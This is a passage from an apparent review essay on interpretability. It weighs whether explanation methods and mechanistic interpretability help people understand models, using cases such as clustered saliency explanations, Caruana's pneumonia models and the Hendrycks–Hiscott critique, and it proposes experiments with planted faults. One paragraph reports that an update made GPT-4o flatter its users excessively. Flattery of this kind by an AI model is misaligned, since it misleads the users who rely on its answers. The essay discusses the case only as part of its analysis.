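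In this case, explanations of single pictures led people to suspect a rule that the model applied to many, and changing the pictures confirmed it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that one image can sometimes expose such a fault. But somebody has to look at the right image and recognise what is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that explanations may not help users who don't know what misleading signal to look for.

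Lapuschkin and colleagues dealt with this problem by examining many explanations together. Their program produces an explanation for every picture in a category and sorts similar explanations into groups for people to inspect. With it, they found that the older classifier had four ways of recognising a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and the other two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

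The program also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled in the edges of photographs that were not square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected explanations for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the fault. A lender could group explanations of its refusals in the same way, and might find a cluster of applicants who had guaranteed someone else's loan.

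Successes like these show that explanations can lead to understanding, but they do not show how often this happens. Researchers rarely publish explanations from which they learned nothing, so successes are easier to find than failures.

Explanations can also help scientists understand the phenomenon a model predicts, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes from understanding the model itself. Suppose biologists train a model to predict which tumours will respond to a drug, and an explanation suggests that a particular gene is important. Even if the explanation describes the model badly, the biologists can switch the gene off in living cells and see whether the drug still works. If it doesn't, they have learned something about tumours.

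Oh's defence depends on that independent test, and he limits it to scientific models that researchers can inspect. It does not help someone who wants to know why a lender refused her. She needs an accurate account of the decision, and a wrong guess about what makes people default would not give her one, even if the guess were useful.

Mechanistic interpretability may have the same scientific use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often struggle to understand the patterns behind the predictions. He says recent papers show that interpretability can help. His company invests heavily in this research, so he is not a neutral judge of its value.

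### Questions that an explanation leaves out

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, makes the best-known argument that explanations direct people to the wrong questions. A rule may be too complicated for people to understand, or they may understand it but not see why it should be the rule. Explanation methods address only the first problem. People given a description of the rule tend to judge it by intuition, but organisations often use machine learning because it finds relationships that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people also need to know how the developers built the model and why they built it that way.

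Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, support part of this argument. They imagine a woman whose spam filter has stopped an email, and list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter stopped this email, how it works, why it disagrees with her, and what really distinguishes spam from ordinary mail. They conclude that existing explanation methods can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of features people understand. Even their list leaves out who decided what counts as spam and who labelled the emails the filter learned from.

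People may still ask a question that a method of explanation cannot answer. In 2020, students in England protested in cities around the country after learning that a simple algorithm had helped to determine their exam grades and had used their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Newman uses the case to show that understanding how a biased system works does not make people trust it. The case also shows that people who learn how a rule works may immediately ask whether it is fair, although it helped here that the rule could be stated in one sentence.

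Some evidence also suggests the opposite effect. In John-Mathews's experiment with an imaginary loan refusal, people who received counterfactual explanations were worse at predicting other cases than people who received none, perhaps because they concentrated on the facts the explanation mentioned. If so, an explanation can narrow a person's attention, though John-Mathews did not ask participants about purpose, data or design.

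The pneumonia models that rated people with asthma as low-risk are a good example of explaining a model and understanding its origins together. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, given one patient who had died and one who had survived, a network rated the first as riskier 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

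The researchers discovered the asthma pattern because they had also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. According to one of its rules, asthma lowered the risk of death, and they assumed that the networks had learned this too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as training it again without those patients, but they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, for example, hospitals relying on a network might have sent them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for real patients, because they could see its mistake about asthma and correct it by changing one weight.

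Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It calculates

risk score = a constant + one curve for each of 46 features + one surface for each of 10 pairs of features

so a doctor can inspect everything it has learned in 56 charts. By the same measure, it put the pair of patients in the right order 85.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a random forest (84.6 per cent), although the comparison did not include a modern neural network. The chart for asthma again showed a lower risk. A doctor could remove it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without affecting the other charts.

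The charts raised further questions about the data. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. The chart for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because someone had entered normal rates as zero.

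Reading the model therefore led people to examine how the hospital had treated its patients and recorded its data, which is where Selbst and Barocas want them to look. But explaining the asthma chart took someone who knew that the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care. Whether the pattern was a mistake depends on the model's task, as London argued. Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for an insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

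### The charge against mechanistic interpretability

Some critics believe the real diversion of effort is mechanistic interpretability, the research that is supposed to provide understanding. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) want AI researchers to spend less on it and to plan on the assumption that it will not work.

They compare large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather. Meteorologists study pressure and temperature rather than every molecule in the atmosphere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think people should study AI models at a similar level. They also doubt that anyone could reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation of a paragraph or so. Such a short explanation would have to leave out rare cases, which are often where the dangers are.

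Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is that the returns on this research have been "roughly nonexistent". They describe a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed people. In 2021, for example, researchers found that a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one data set and to quite different sentences in another. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months tracing how the model Chinchilla performed a single task, but the parts they identified worked less well when they changed the task's format slightly.

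That verdict is too harsh. They list saliency maps as a failure, though these are not mechanistic by Barez and colleagues' definition. They also leave out the circuit tracing that Anthropic published weeks earlier, including the experiment in which researchers made a model answer "Sacramento" by replacing its features for Texas. The argument about terabytes, like Suzuki and Wang's theorem, does not count against partial explanations, such as a paragraph that correctly describes one dangerous mechanism.

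They support some research on the insides of models. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks has worked on this method. It may be a better use of effort, but it also looks inside models, so the disagreement is partly about which level to study.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics in general. He points out that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they behave deterministically, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. The comparison is limited, since biologists do much of their work at the level of organs and populations, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would advise.

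Potts also lists practical benefits. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus designed one of the best image classifiers of the time using a method for visualising what a network had learned. But he counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, which makes it hard for the field to fail. Some of his examples are better evidence for the value of analysis in general than for that of tracing circuits.

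Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety to point to. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed this from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests for now. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

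In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues list wasted resources among the field's risks. Training the kind of copy used in circuit tracing can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, even for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A developer that insisted on complete understanding before releasing anything would also delay useful products and learn less from how people use them. Barez and colleagues treat the harm from overinvestment as a long-term risk and do not claim to have measured it. They recommend that anyone planning a large investment in this research first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money.

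The gain from the next investment is a better test than the field's past record. Suppose a developer employs ten testers who find 40 serious faults a year. Two more testers would find only 2 more faults, because the easy ones are already known, while two people studying the model's mechanisms would find 3 that the tests miss. The developer would gain more by hiring people to study mechanisms, even though testing has the better record, with 4 faults per person compared with 1.5. These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favour testing. Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right about the past and still be wrong about the next investment, and so could the critics of explanation methods.

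### What evidence would settle the dispute

One could test whether explanation research displaces other work by comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant for explanation methods with researchers who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. If the winners went on to do less work on testing, readable models or internal mechanisms than the others, the grant would have diverted them. If they did just as much of that work and also produced explanation methods, the grant would have added to research overall.

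A regulator could use companies' budgets and repair records to check whether they use explanations as a substitute for examining their systems. It could ask credit agencies how much they spent on testing, and how many faults they found and corrected, before and after the EU court's 2025 ruling on explanations. It would need similar figures from companies outside the EU, because spending on AI has changed for many other reasons. If testing fell after companies began to send out explanations, the critics would have the documented cases they now lack.

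An experiment could test whether explanations distract people from questions about purpose, data and design. Researchers could build a lending system with several planted faults, such as a wrong figure in one person's file, training data without any guarantors, and an unjustified rule that counts every guarantee as a debt. One group of reviewers would receive the design records, and another would receive the same records plus explanations of individual refusals. If the second group found fewer of the faults in the training data and the rule, the explanations would have distracted them. If they found more, because a strange refusal had led them to read the records more closely, the critics would be wrong, at least about reviewers with time to read both the records and the explanations.

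The same approach would work for mechanistic interpretability. Several teams would get equal budgets and a model with hidden faults. Some teams would spend their whole budget on tests, while others would spend part of it studying the model's internals. The people who planted the faults should not be on any team. Some of the faults should be of kinds the teams have not seen before, because the main argument for looking inside a model is that testers may not know what to test for.
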